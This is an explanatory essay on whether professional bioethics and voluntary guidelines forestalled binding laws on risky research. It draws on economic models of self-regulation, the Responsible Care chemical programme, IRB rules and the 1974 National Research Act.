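# Did professional bioethics take the place of binding rules on risky research?

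## Ethics review, binding rules and what it would mean for one to replace the other

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Since about 1970 it has also been a profession, with its own institutes, journals, university posts and seats on government commissions. Bioethicists write about dying patients, organ transplants and genetic engineering, and they advise hospitals, funders and legislatures on what doctors and scientists may do. Over the same period, governments, especially the US government, have responded to public alarm about biological research mostly with advisory commissions, review committees and guidelines, and much less often with laws that carry fines or prison terms.

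Some critics suspect that ethics institutions kept some laws from passing by giving worried citizens and legislators an alternative. Critics of AI companies now make a similar charge, which they call "ethics washing". Defenders of bioethics answer that ethics bodies did work no statute could do, or prepared the ground for later statutes. Which side is right depends a good deal on what counts as replacing a law. It also depends on who did the replacing, because people use the word "bioethics" loosely for several largely unconnected groups.

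### How bioethics became a profession

The usual history of bioethics begins with research scandals. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately gave children hepatitis. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published 22 examples of unethical experiments. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, adds a less familiar origin within medicine and science. Doctors who had learned to keep dying patients alive wanted outside advice on when to stop, and in 1957 an international congress of anaesthetists put the question to Pope Pius XII. Geneticists with the atomic bomb in mind told a 1963 conference in Ohio that biologists had a duty to warn society about what their field was making possible.

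In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded what became the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971. In 1974 Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which could make recommendations but not enforce them. Its Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook published the same year, turned similar principles into a teachable method. During the 1980s and 1990s bioethicists became a regular part of hospitals and medical schools.

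The early years of the Hastings Center give the most support to the suspicion that bioethics displaced binding rules. "You people should quit talking and get some laws passed," one critic urged. The Center decided against this and instead wrote guidelines for technologies that it presumed would go ahead. It addressed doctors and scientists more than the public, and stayed out of a lawsuit by Black organisations against compulsory sickle-cell screening of schoolchildren. Funding pressure pushed the Center in the same direction. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, refused to renew a grant, partly because it thought the Center was biased against technology. The NIH also complained that the Center had given screening agencies no guidelines.

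From this and similar episodes, Stevens concludes that bioethics turned a political criticism of science into an ethical question, which officials could manage "through guidelines and regulations rather than activism or advocacy". This means that guidelines and regulations displaced protest, not that ethics displaced law. Declining to campaign for a law is also different from stopping one. The profession itself describes lawmaking as part of its work. The encyclopedia entry *Bioethics* divides the field into theoretical, clinical, cultural and "regulatory and policy" branches. The regulatory branch develops laws and rules, such as the legal definition of death by the loss of brain function, which its practitioners worked on in the early 1970s.

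### Three actors, two dangers

Scientists sometimes regulate themselves, and they can do so without bioethicists or officials. In 1974 and 1975, leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) and met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions.

Review committees can block research. An institutional review board (IRB) is a local committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. According to Williams (2005), *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects*, a report for Congress, an IRB must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. The rules do not require an ethicist. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) does the same job for research involving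 recombinant DNA and, at many institutions, other biological hazards. It also has at least five members, two of them outsiders who represent the local community.

Professional bioethicists study, teach and advise. They may sit on a committee, but only the committee can refuse to approve research. Surprisingly few have worked on laboratory hazards. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, finds little contact between bioethicists and bench scientists over biosafety, meaning the prevention of accidental infections and escapes. When scientists and administrators from several US agencies met in October 2020 to discuss biosafety policy, no ethicist attended. Resnik makes an exception for dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause harm. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2026), an article in the journal *Bioethics*, calls the bioethical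 discussion of even that subject scant. If guidelines did replace a law on dangerous laboratory work, scientists and their funders are more likely than bioethicists to have caused this directly. The profession might still have contributed indirectly, by making an ethics committee the response everyone expects to a scare, but that hypothesis is harder to check.

The danger to people who take part in research also needs to be separated from the danger to everyone else, because participants can at least give or withhold consent. Research can also harm a participant's family, the laboratory's neighbours or, with a contagious enough pathogen, people on other continents.

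IRBs exist to protect research participants. The National Commission, in the Federal Register (1978), called their review the primary mechanism for protecting the rights of human subjects, and the Common Rule, the shared federal regulations on such research, limits them to that role. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. That exclusion would seem to cover a method that a malicious reader could turn into a weapon. An experiment that makes a virus more contagious in ferrets has no human subjects, so it never comes before an IRB.

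Even when a study has human subjects, the rules barely cover bystanders. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, reviewed them in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) and found two explicit provisions: a duty to report unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", and protections for fetuses and newborns. Among its examples of risks left open is that a gene therapy patient may shed the virus that carries the new gene and pass it to relatives or nurses. Many IRBs consider such risks anyway, and the committee recommended that all of them do so when the risk is more than minimal. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues had encountered the same gap while serving on a panel about a proposal to deliberately infect healthy volunteers, as they described in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018).

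Some scientists have tried to extend the older codes to cover the public. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, permits a dangerous experiment only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough and can't be achieved more safely. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, hold experiments that create new pandemic-capable pathogens to that standard. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that Lipsitch and co-authors concede that the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report deal with research on human subjects, but argue that the reasons behind them apply more widely. They may be right, but their argument gave no IRB any new authority, and the quality of IRB review is weak evidence of how well anyone protects the public from an escaped pathogen.

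### A scale of force

Rules about research differ in the consequences of ignoring them, and ignoring advice has none. In 2010 a presidential bioethics commission recommended that the new field of synthetic biology regulate itself. Stevens notes that the recommendations were unenforceable, and 58 civil society organisations signed a letter of protest.

A professional code has slightly more force. A doctor who flouts the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, risks losing colleagues' respect. Guidelines tend to be more detailed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first published its laboratory safety manual in 1984, and laboratories around the world use its four levels of precaution. These range from wiping down surfaces when working with harmless bacteria to wearing air-supplied suits in an isolated building when working with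 Ebola. Departing from the manual is not in itself an offence, but it can put a grant or job at risk if the funder or employer has made following the manual a condition.

That last arrangement is a funding condition, a rule that binds only those who take a funder's money and is enforced mainly by withdrawing that money. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research is a current example. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research, disputed experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026). Violators lose their federal funds and can receive no new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy contains no general prohibition, though the headline of CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* might suggest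 one. The government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work.

The binding rule is at the top of the scale. It is backed by statute, applies regardless of who funds the work, and carries legal penalties. After someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, Congress passed two acts that control who may possess, use and transfer a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. The list had 68 entries when Resnik wrote. Both universities and companies that have never taken federal money must obey these acts.

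The Common Rule is hard to classify. It is part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and people ordinarily call it law. Yet under the text HHS publishes, its main sanction is that an agency may suspend or end its support for a project and may count the noncompliance against the institution's later applications. For most purposes it therefore belongs with the funding conditions, but the Food and Drug Administration has parallel regulations that also cover privately funded trials of drugs and devices.

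The scale ranks rules by legal backing and reach, but a higher-ranked rule does not always carry a more damaging penalty. Losing federal grants for five years could close an academic laboratory, while a large company might pay a modest statutory fine and carry on.

### What counts as substitution

Substitution here means that an ethics body or a voluntary rule prevents, weakens or delays a proposed binding rule. The clearest case is a bill that fails because legislators think a new committee will be enough. Delay and weakening are partial forms of substitution, and they are easier to overlook because a law still passes. A legislature may spend years waiting for a commission to report before it passes a statute, or drafters may leave out whatever a voluntary code already seems to cover.

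An ethics body may also complement law or lead to it, without replacing it. The Common Rule illustrates both. It leaves in force any state or local law that gives research subjects additional protection, so IRB review and a stricter statute can both apply. It also requires agency heads to follow the principles of the Belmont Report when they decide which activities the rule covers. A commission with no enforcement power wrote the report, and its principles now have regulatory force, though only as a condition of funding. One institution can do several of these things in turn, for example by delaying a statute for ten years and then supplying most of its wording.

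A charge of substitution has to survive four questions:

1. Was a binding rule on offer?
2. Is there evidence that the ethics body or guideline helped to stop it?
3. Was the result weaker or narrower than the rule on offer?
4. Would other causes have stopped it anyway?

A draft regulation from an agency with the authority to issue it would be evidence that a binding rule was on offer, and so would a bill that had reached a committee vote. A bill that was only introduced is weaker evidence, and a wish for a law is not evidence at all. Williams found bills to revise the Common Rule in every Congress from 1997 to 2005, which shows that some members remained interested in the subject, but not that any of the bills came close to passing.

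Evidence that the ethics body helped defeat a bill has to show more than that the bill failed after the body issued guidelines. The bill may have failed because universities or industry opposed it, the government changed, or new evidence showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The best evidence would be a legislator who dropped the bill and cited the new guidelines as the reason at the time, or a lobbyist's letter that made the same argument to someone who then changed a vote. Comparing the guidelines with the bill means looking at whom each covers, which of the two dangers each addresses, and what penalty a violation carries. Guidelines can be stricter in substance than the failed bill, in which case the public lost less than the bill's failure alone suggests.

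The question about other causes is the hard one because the answer depends on what would have happened without professional bioethics. A single scandal tends to produce both a demand for legislation and a new ethics body, so the two appear together whether or not either affects the other. Opponents of a bill have good reason to praise the voluntary alternative even if money or ideology has already settled their vote, so the speeches most useful for showing influence are also the least trustworthy. And where everybody assumed that a committee was dealing with the matter, nobody drafted a bill, so the archives hold no record of the committee's effect.

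The history of bioethics shows how easily people can mistake a sequence of events for cause and effect. The public learned only in 1972 of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute were already at work by then, yet accounts of the profession's origins often include the study. Stevens concludes that even the earlier scandals may have preceded bioethics without producing it. The same caution applies to the critics' argument, since the evidence so far shows only that protest faded after ethics committees rose. Stevens admits this about one part of the thesis, the claim that scientists largely stopped raising public alarms once ethics bodies existed, and says that it needs more investigation.

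According to Stevens, professional historians had not yet worked systematically through the archives by 2014, and most histories of bioethics came from bioethicists or from social scientists, some of whom had worked with bioethicists. Comparing countries can partly make up for these limits. If two countries faced the same technique in the same years, and one passed a statute while the other adopted only guidelines, there are fewer plausible causes for the difference. But legislatures and research funding also differ between countries, and either difference might explain the result even if ethics played no part.

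## How voluntary rules can reduce the demand for law

A voluntary guideline can stop a bill even if it persuades nobody that the bill is a bad idea. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and people who think the guideline has dealt with most of a problem may decide that the rest isn't worth the effort. Economists call this pre-emption, but "forestalling" is a clearer name because American lawyers use "pre-emption" to mean national law displacing state law.

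### The arithmetic of a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the idea into a formal model of industrial pollution. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to organise and enter politics, which is expensive. If they do, the government sets a binding standard under pressure from both sides; otherwise, companies make only the voluntary cuts.

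In earlier economic models, a company keeps a rival out of its market, usually by making entry less profitable. For instance, it might build so much capacity that prices would collapse if anyone else started producing. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies deter citizens from entering politics by making them better off, so that a law would bring them little further benefit.

A stripped-down version fits on one line. Let L be the harm that a law would prevent, V the harm that the voluntary rule already prevents, and C the cost of the campaign. If the campaign is sure to succeed, citizens undertake it only when

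L − V > C

To head off the campaign, the companies must raise V to L − C, and they have no reason to go further. They will go that far if it costs them less than obeying the law would. If C is larger than L, they need do nothing, because nobody would campaign against them even if they made no effort. Voluntary restraint in this model is therefore a response to a credible threat. Maxwell and colleagues tested this against data on toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased.

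As an invented example, suppose a law would cut harm by 100 and a campaign for it would cost 30. Without guidelines, citizens campaign, and the public comes out 70 ahead. If scientists adopt guidelines that cut harm by 75, a law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is then 75 ahead, slightly better off than with the law, because it avoids the cost of a campaign. But if the guidelines cut harm by only 20 and everyone believes they cut it by 75, there is still no campaign, and the public suffers 80 of harm that the law would have prevented.

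| Illustration | Harm the guidelines prevent | Gain campaigners expect from a law | Do they campaign? | Harm prevented, minus campaign costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 0 | 100 | Yes | 70 |
| Strong guidelines | 75 | 25 | No | 75 |
| Weak guidelines, and everyone knows it | 20 | 80 | Yes | 70 |
| Weak guidelines that everyone thinks are strong | 20 | 25 | No | 20 |
| Middling guidelines, and campaigners receive half the benefit of a law | 50 | 25 | No | 50 |

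The last row shows that the public can lose even when nobody is mistaken. Campaigners usually bear the whole cost of a campaign but receive only part of the benefit. Here the law would add 50 to what the guidelines achieve, and the campaign would cost 30. The campaigners' own share of the added benefit is only 25, so they don't campaign. Research on contagious pathogens might fit this row, because the laboratory's neighbours are the people most likely to campaign, while much of the benefit of a law would go to people on other continents.

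A campaign is also easier to forestall when its outcome is uncertain. If the campaign in the example has only an even chance of success, citizens should halve the gain they expect, and guidelines that prevent 40 are enough to keep them from campaigning. A bill with strong opponents is already uncertain to pass, so an ethics body may be enough to stop a bill that other forces had nearly defeated.

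Later theorists added time and lobbying. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled regulators, companies and boycotting activists over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays the law. De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings in which companies profit by lobbying for inefficient rules and then collecting the rewards of being "good citizens" under them. A historian who found a weak law alongside an admirable voluntary code might then wrongly conclude that the code had weakened the law, when the same companies' lobbying had led to both.

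### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The model assumes that people lose interest in a law when a voluntary rule appears. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists reached through the conservation organisation Audubon, and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much each group still wanted the government to act. Relatively modest programmes reduced demand for stricter regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

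The officials matter most for the history of bioethics because bills die in legislatures, where the public's mood is only one influence. The finding about full participation is also useful, because a code that leaves out some companies gives campaigners an obvious argument for a law to deal with the holdouts. Funding conditions don't cover privately funded laboratories, so they should be less effective at preventing a law than a promise from the whole field.

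*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) describes the work of Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception in research that had rarely asked whether private rules change what voters want. But six related experiments on climate and pension policy had similar results. For climate, the mild policy was a "nudge", which steers people without compelling them. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The forceful policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Among 201 people recruited online, 70% of those who could choose only between the tax and nothing supported the tax. Among those who could also choose the nudge, or both policies together, 55% supported the tax.

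A repeat of the experiment with 800 people found smaller drops in support for the carbon tax, from 72% to 63% when the tax was described mildly and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed higher bills. Neither drop was statistically significant by the usual standard. In a further experiment with about 800 people, support fell from 45% to 26% when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax, but a nudge about retirement savings did not change support. So people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Expertise did little to prevent the drop. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, most of them with experience of policy work, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, compared with 59% when they had already decided on the nudge.

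Participants also rated the nudge as at least about as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions far less. This matches the fourth row of the table, a weak measure that people think is strong. In the last experiment, some participants learned how little the nudge would achieve before they decided. Of these, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who saw the nudge without this information. They also continued to support the nudge. If research guidelines work the same way, publishing honest figures on what they achieve should revive interest in a law without reducing support for the guidelines.

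The participants made imaginary choices in a few minutes, with no lobbyist, party or budget involved, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how often real bills fail for this reason. One comparison within the experiments also favours a rival explanation, that opponents who stress the burden of a law may not need a voluntary alternative. Stressing the cost of the tax reduced support by about 26 percentage points, more than the presence of a nudge did in any of the six experiments.

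### Responsible Care

Experiments on opinion do not show whether voluntary rules work as people believe they do. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, launched in October 1989 by the main American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. The programme fits Nash's finding that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

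Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies should do but let them decide how much to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company might have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress in a report that the chief executive signed. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

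King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal rules required these plants to report their toxic emissions every year. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the industry's voluntary programme tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members, by roughly a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm but more confident that it had not helped.

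Yet the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same decade. Companies outside the programme accounted for most of the acceleration in cuts after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly, by turning the attention of activists and investors towards non-members, who then reduced their emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this evidence hard to interpret. Companies choose whether to join, and those that find it hardest to cut pollution may be the ones that do. The earlier study also used yearly output figures that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining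 Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. A change at the Louisiana plant can then be attributed more plausibly to the programme. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to another, which they tested for.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution, relative to plant size, that they could credit to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so membership would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. Both studies cover a period when the programme had no outside inspectors. The association began requiring third-party certification in 2002.

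Responsible Care therefore delivered much less than it promised, but it is a weaker example of a code that stopped a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research in the association's confidential papers that portrays the programme as a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This is evidence of a motive, but in 1990, a year after the launch, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require strict controls on a long list of hazardous air pollutants, many of which chemical plants emit. The law might have been stricter still without Responsible Care, but neither study tested this.

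### When a voluntary rule makes a law easier

Voluntary rules can also make a law more likely. In the same inequality, guidelines raise V, which reduces what a law would add, but they may also lower C, the cost of getting one passed. Legislators can copy existing definitions, levels of precaution and inspection routines, and institutions already have people trained to apply the rules. Laboratories that already comply would lose little from a statute and might welcome one that made their less careful competitors bear the same costs. In the example, guidelines that cut harm by 75 left a gain of 25, too little to justify a campaign costing 30. If the guidelines also reduce that cost to 20, the campaign goes ahead.

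A voluntary rule can also work well because a law backs it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to inspect one another's plants. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research they draw on, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox hypothesize from this comparison that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". They mention independent certifiers and the press as alternatives to the state.

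In the nuclear case, voluntary rules and law worked together. The companies' inspectors knew the plants better than the government's did, but only the government could close a plant. If the government's commission had given way to the industry's institute, the institute would probably have been less effective too.

### What the two mechanisms predict about risky research

If guidelines forestalled laws on hazardous biology, we would expect scientists to have written or tightened them when a bill was advancing and relaxed them once legislation was no longer likely. We would also expect support for the bill to have fallen after the guidelines appeared, especially among legislators who thought the guidelines applied to all researchers, and to have risen again after an accident or a leak showed that the guidelines were less effective than people had thought. The obvious cases to check are the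 recombinant DNA bills that failed in the US Congress in 1977 and 1978, after the NIH had issued guidelines.

If voluntary guidelines helped bring about law, later statutes should reuse the guidelines' wording and keep on the staff who administered them, and scientists who already followed the guidelines should be among the statutes' supporters. Britain's law on embryo research, which came after a voluntary licensing scheme, may be an example. The safety frameworks that AI companies have written for themselves may eventually fit both predictions.

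In the model, the people whom the law would bind act first. In biology, these are scientists and their institutions. An ethics body could still affect the outcome by changing what the public believes. When a respected commission describes a set of guidelines as adequate, the public's estimate of V rises, whether or not the guidelines have improved.

Beliefs about laboratory safety are also harder to correct than beliefs about pollution. King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care because chemical plants had to publish their emissions every year. They left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to show much about a company. With dangerous pathogens, however, people mainly fear the rare accident, and a laboratory code might be useless for decades before an escape revealed the problem. Scientists do have an incentive that a chemical company's managers mostly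 lack, because the person at the bench is likely to be infected first. This gives them a reason to follow precautions that protect themselves, but less reason to give up an experiment that mainly endangers people outside the building.

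## The 1974 bargain: local review committees instead of a national regulator

Before Congress took up any bill on recombinant DNA, it had considered a national regulator for research on people and settled for a milder system of local review committees. The episode began on 25 July 1972, when Jean Heller of the Associated Press revealed the Tuskegee study, using documents from a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had followed several hundred Black men in Alabama to learn the effects of untreated syphilis.

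Two of the men testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1973. *Who Shall Decide When Doctors Disagree* (Ratnoff, 1975) summarises their evidence and their lawyer's. Doctors had told them they had "bad blood", but never that they had syphilis or were part of a study. The organisers attracted them with free meals, free medicine and help with burial costs. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, when health officials tried to get penicillin to every American with syphilis, the study's sponsors told the men not to seek treatment.

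Committee review already existed before 1974. The NIH had required it since 1953 for hazardous research at its own hospital, and in 1966 the Surgeon General extended the requirement to outside institutions with Public Health Service grants. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, an ethics committee had reviewed the Willowbrook hepatitis study, and the Tuskegee study had apparently been reviewed too. Both studies continued until the press exposed them.

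### The proposed Board

A proposal for a regulator followed within eight weeks. The Congressional Record entry *S3951 National Human Experimentation Standards Boards Act* (1972) is dated 15 September. In the next Congress, S. 934 proposed a board of almost the same name.

Accounts disagree about whose idea the Board was. In the Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, Carl Elliott, a philosopher who writes about research scandals, credits Senator Hubert Humphrey and says that he introduced the bill after the Tuskegee hearings. The National Academies credit Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearings. The Senate numbers bills in order of introduction, so the Board's bill, S. 934, came before S. 974, which the subcommittee was already discussing at its hearings of 7 and 8 March. The Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee published those hearings as *Quality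 of health care, human experimentation, 1973* (1973). The Board was therefore a response to the newspaper story, and probably not to the testimony.

Ratnoff listed the bills that followed Tuskegee. They differed mainly in whether a national body would make rules or only study the subject.

| Measure | What it would have created | Power over research |
|---|---|---|
| S. 934 | A National Human Experimentation Standards Board | Write guidelines and review experiments to enforce them |
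| H.R. 10403 | A commission of 11 members | Regulate projects funded by the health department |
| S. 2072 | A national commission on human subjects | Set rules for research, procedures for local committees and rates of compensation for injuries |
| S. 878 | Committees at institutions with federal funds | Review risky projects under detailed rules on consent |
| S.J. Res. 71 | A commission of scientists, lawyers, theologians and others | None beyond studying the subject |
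| National Research Act, as passed | A temporary commission, a permanent advisory council and a duty to have local committees | National bodies advise, local committees approve or refuse |

A further bill from Senator Jacob Javits, S. 974, aimed to increase the emphasis on the ethical and social implications of research.

The fullest design for a regulator came from a panel that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (now Health and Human Services, or HHS) had appointed to investigate Tuskegee. In *Report on Charge III*, Katz, Brown and colleagues asked Congress to create a permanent National Human Investigation Board. They wanted it outside the department because they doubted that an agency that conducted and paid for so much research could judge research dispassionately. The Board would regulate all federally supported research on human subjects and ideally private research too,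 though they expected trouble over jurisdiction.

Their Board would have written detailed policies, set up appeals for researchers who disagreed with a committee, and designed no-fault insurance for injured subjects. Above all, it would have published important decisions so that policy could develop case by case, as the common law had. Local committees would have stayed, with the Board above them. Katz and colleagues called prior review an important advance but listed its faults. The department's standards were vague, and committees often neglected a project once they had approved it. Nobody published the committees' decisions, and the department had no effective way to deal with people who ignored its policies.

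### A statute without a regulator

President Nixon signed the National Research Act on 12 July 1974. It required institutions that sought grants or contracts under the Public Health Service Act to have an institutional review board, and it created the National Commission that later wrote the Belmont Report. The Commission was to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research on people and to recommend rules to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. At most five of its 11 members could be research scientists.

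The Secretary could reject a recommendation but had to publish the reasons, which gave the Commission a little more leverage than most advisers have. The Act also set a binding rule on one subject. Until the Commission had made recommendations, the department could not support research on living human fetuses before or after an induced abortion, unless the research was meant to help the fetus survive.

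The large margins, 311 to 10 in the House and 72 to 14 in the Senate, are weaker evidence of support for regulation than they seem. Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress* records the bill's full title, which puts a programme of research awards first and the protection of human subjects second. The Nixon administration had proposed drastic changes to federal support for training medical researchers, and Congress wrote the first half of the Act to resist them, so a senator who cared only about medical schools had a good reason to vote yes.

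Elliott calls the result "a watered-down political compromise". In his account, the medical establishment vigorously opposed regulation, the Board bill failed, and Kennedy then introduced a weaker bill that relied on the kind of local committee that already existed. In the Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, the lawyers Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf judge the Act more favorably, as an ethical landmark that needs an update. But they also describe a retreat, from the permanent commission first proposed to one limited to less than three years.

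Alexander Capron, a law professor who had written with Katz on experiments, posted a correction under their essay. The Act did provide for a permanent body, a National Advisory Council of seven to 15 members, which was to take over from the Commission. Ratnoff's 1975 description of the statute and Voteview's summary of the bill both support this. According to Capron, the department's leaders thought the Council unnecessary after Congress created a President's Commission in 1978 to study ethics in medicine and research across the whole government. The Council could only have advised, which limits the importance of the correction, but Congress had intended somebody to keep watching the rules and the local boards indefinitely.

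On 30 May 1974, six weeks before Nixon signed the Act, the department turned its existing policy on human subjects into formal regulations. Capron says it did so while "scrambling to demonstrate to Congress that legislation was not needed".

He was writing 50 years later, but older evidence supports his account. In 1975 Ratnoff gave the "looming certainty of federal legislation" as one reason for the regulations. The National Academies cite a government staff member, Tropp, who said that pressure from Congress made the department publish in haste. Its health officials wrote the rules without the agencies that funded social science, and the negotiations that were supposed to correct this never took place. The dates also fit his account. A House subcommittee held hearings, *Biomedical research ethics and the protection of human research subjects* (1974), on 27 and 28 September 1973. The department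 proposed its rules on 9 October, according to its notice that November, *Protection of Human Subjects* (1973). It could not have written them in the 11 days after the House hearings, so it must have started earlier, perhaps during the Senate hearings.

If the department aimed to prevent a statute, it failed, but it may have helped shape the one that passed. Under S. 2072, a commission would have set the rules for research. Congress merged that bill into the National Research Act, which had the commission make recommendations and the Secretary decide on them, so the department kept the power to make the rules. According to the National Academies, the Act also endorsed the regulations that the department was about to issue.

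### What an IRB can do

A researcher who wants to study people submits a protocol, which sets out the study's aims and procedures. Williams lists what an IRB must find before approving it. The risks to subjects must be as low as possible, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The choice of subjects must be equitable. The researcher must plan to obtain informed consent and, where appropriate, to protect privacy and monitor the data for signs of harm. Children, prisoners and other people who are easily pressured need extra safeguards.

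The main criteria correspond to the three principles of the Belmont Report, which the Commission had reduced from seven. Respect for persons supports the rule on consent, beneficence supports weighing risks against benefits, and justice supports choosing subjects fairly. The Commission added the requirement on fair selection. According to Ratnoff, the 1974 regulations already required committees to check consent and compare risks with benefits, but did not require them to determine whether subjects were chosen fairly, a large omission after Tuskegee. HHS replaced the regulations in 1981 in response to the Commission's work, and the new ones became the basis of the Common Rule.

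An IRB may approve a protocol, demand changes or refuse. Approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting, and at least one member present must have mainly nonscientific concerns. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not take part in the review. If a study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk of daily life or a routine examination, the chair or an experienced member can often review it alone, and may approve it but not refuse it. After approval, the board receives reports of unanticipated problems and of the researcher's proposed changes. Under the rules Williams described in 2005, it also had to review each project again at least once a year.

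An IRB cannot make policy for anyone else. Rothstein and Wolf report that boards still rarely share their reviews outside their own institutions, half a century after Katz and colleagues complained of the same thing.

### Where its authority ends

The Common Rule is a funding condition because of the source of the government's authority. *HEW Proposed Policy on the Protection of Human Subjects*, a 1975 law review note, traces the department's rules to the Secretary's power to attach conditions to grants. Rules about experimental drugs rest instead on the federal power over interstate commerce, so they also cover companies that never apply for a grant. A privately funded psychology experiment may not need an IRB. Many universities choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research. Maryland and Virginia require it by law, but Rothstein and Wolf say there is little enforcement.

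Both common types of review board have a built-in conflict of interest. A university that reviews its own researchers also receives the grants they bring in. A commercial board depends on repeat business from the sponsors whose studies it judges, and may attract them by being quick and agreeable. Commercial and other independent boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to a federal audit as summarized by UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas. Board members with a conflict must step aside, but this rule doesn't address conflicts of the whole institution.

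In its audit *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and found that few are inspected. The HHS office that enforces the Common Rule aims for three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021, according to the trade article *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* (2023). At that combined pace, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit every board once.

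Neither agency had examined how well the boards protect research subjects. GAO recommended that the agencies work out how many inspections they need and find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness, and HHS agreed. A low inspection rate would make it hard for the government to tell a careful board from a careless one, though it does not prove that boards are careless.

Section 46.111 of the Common Rule excludes long-range effects, such as those on public policy. The National Commission had recommended something similar in 1978. According to the National Academies, such harm might come from results that reflect badly on a population group the subjects belong to.

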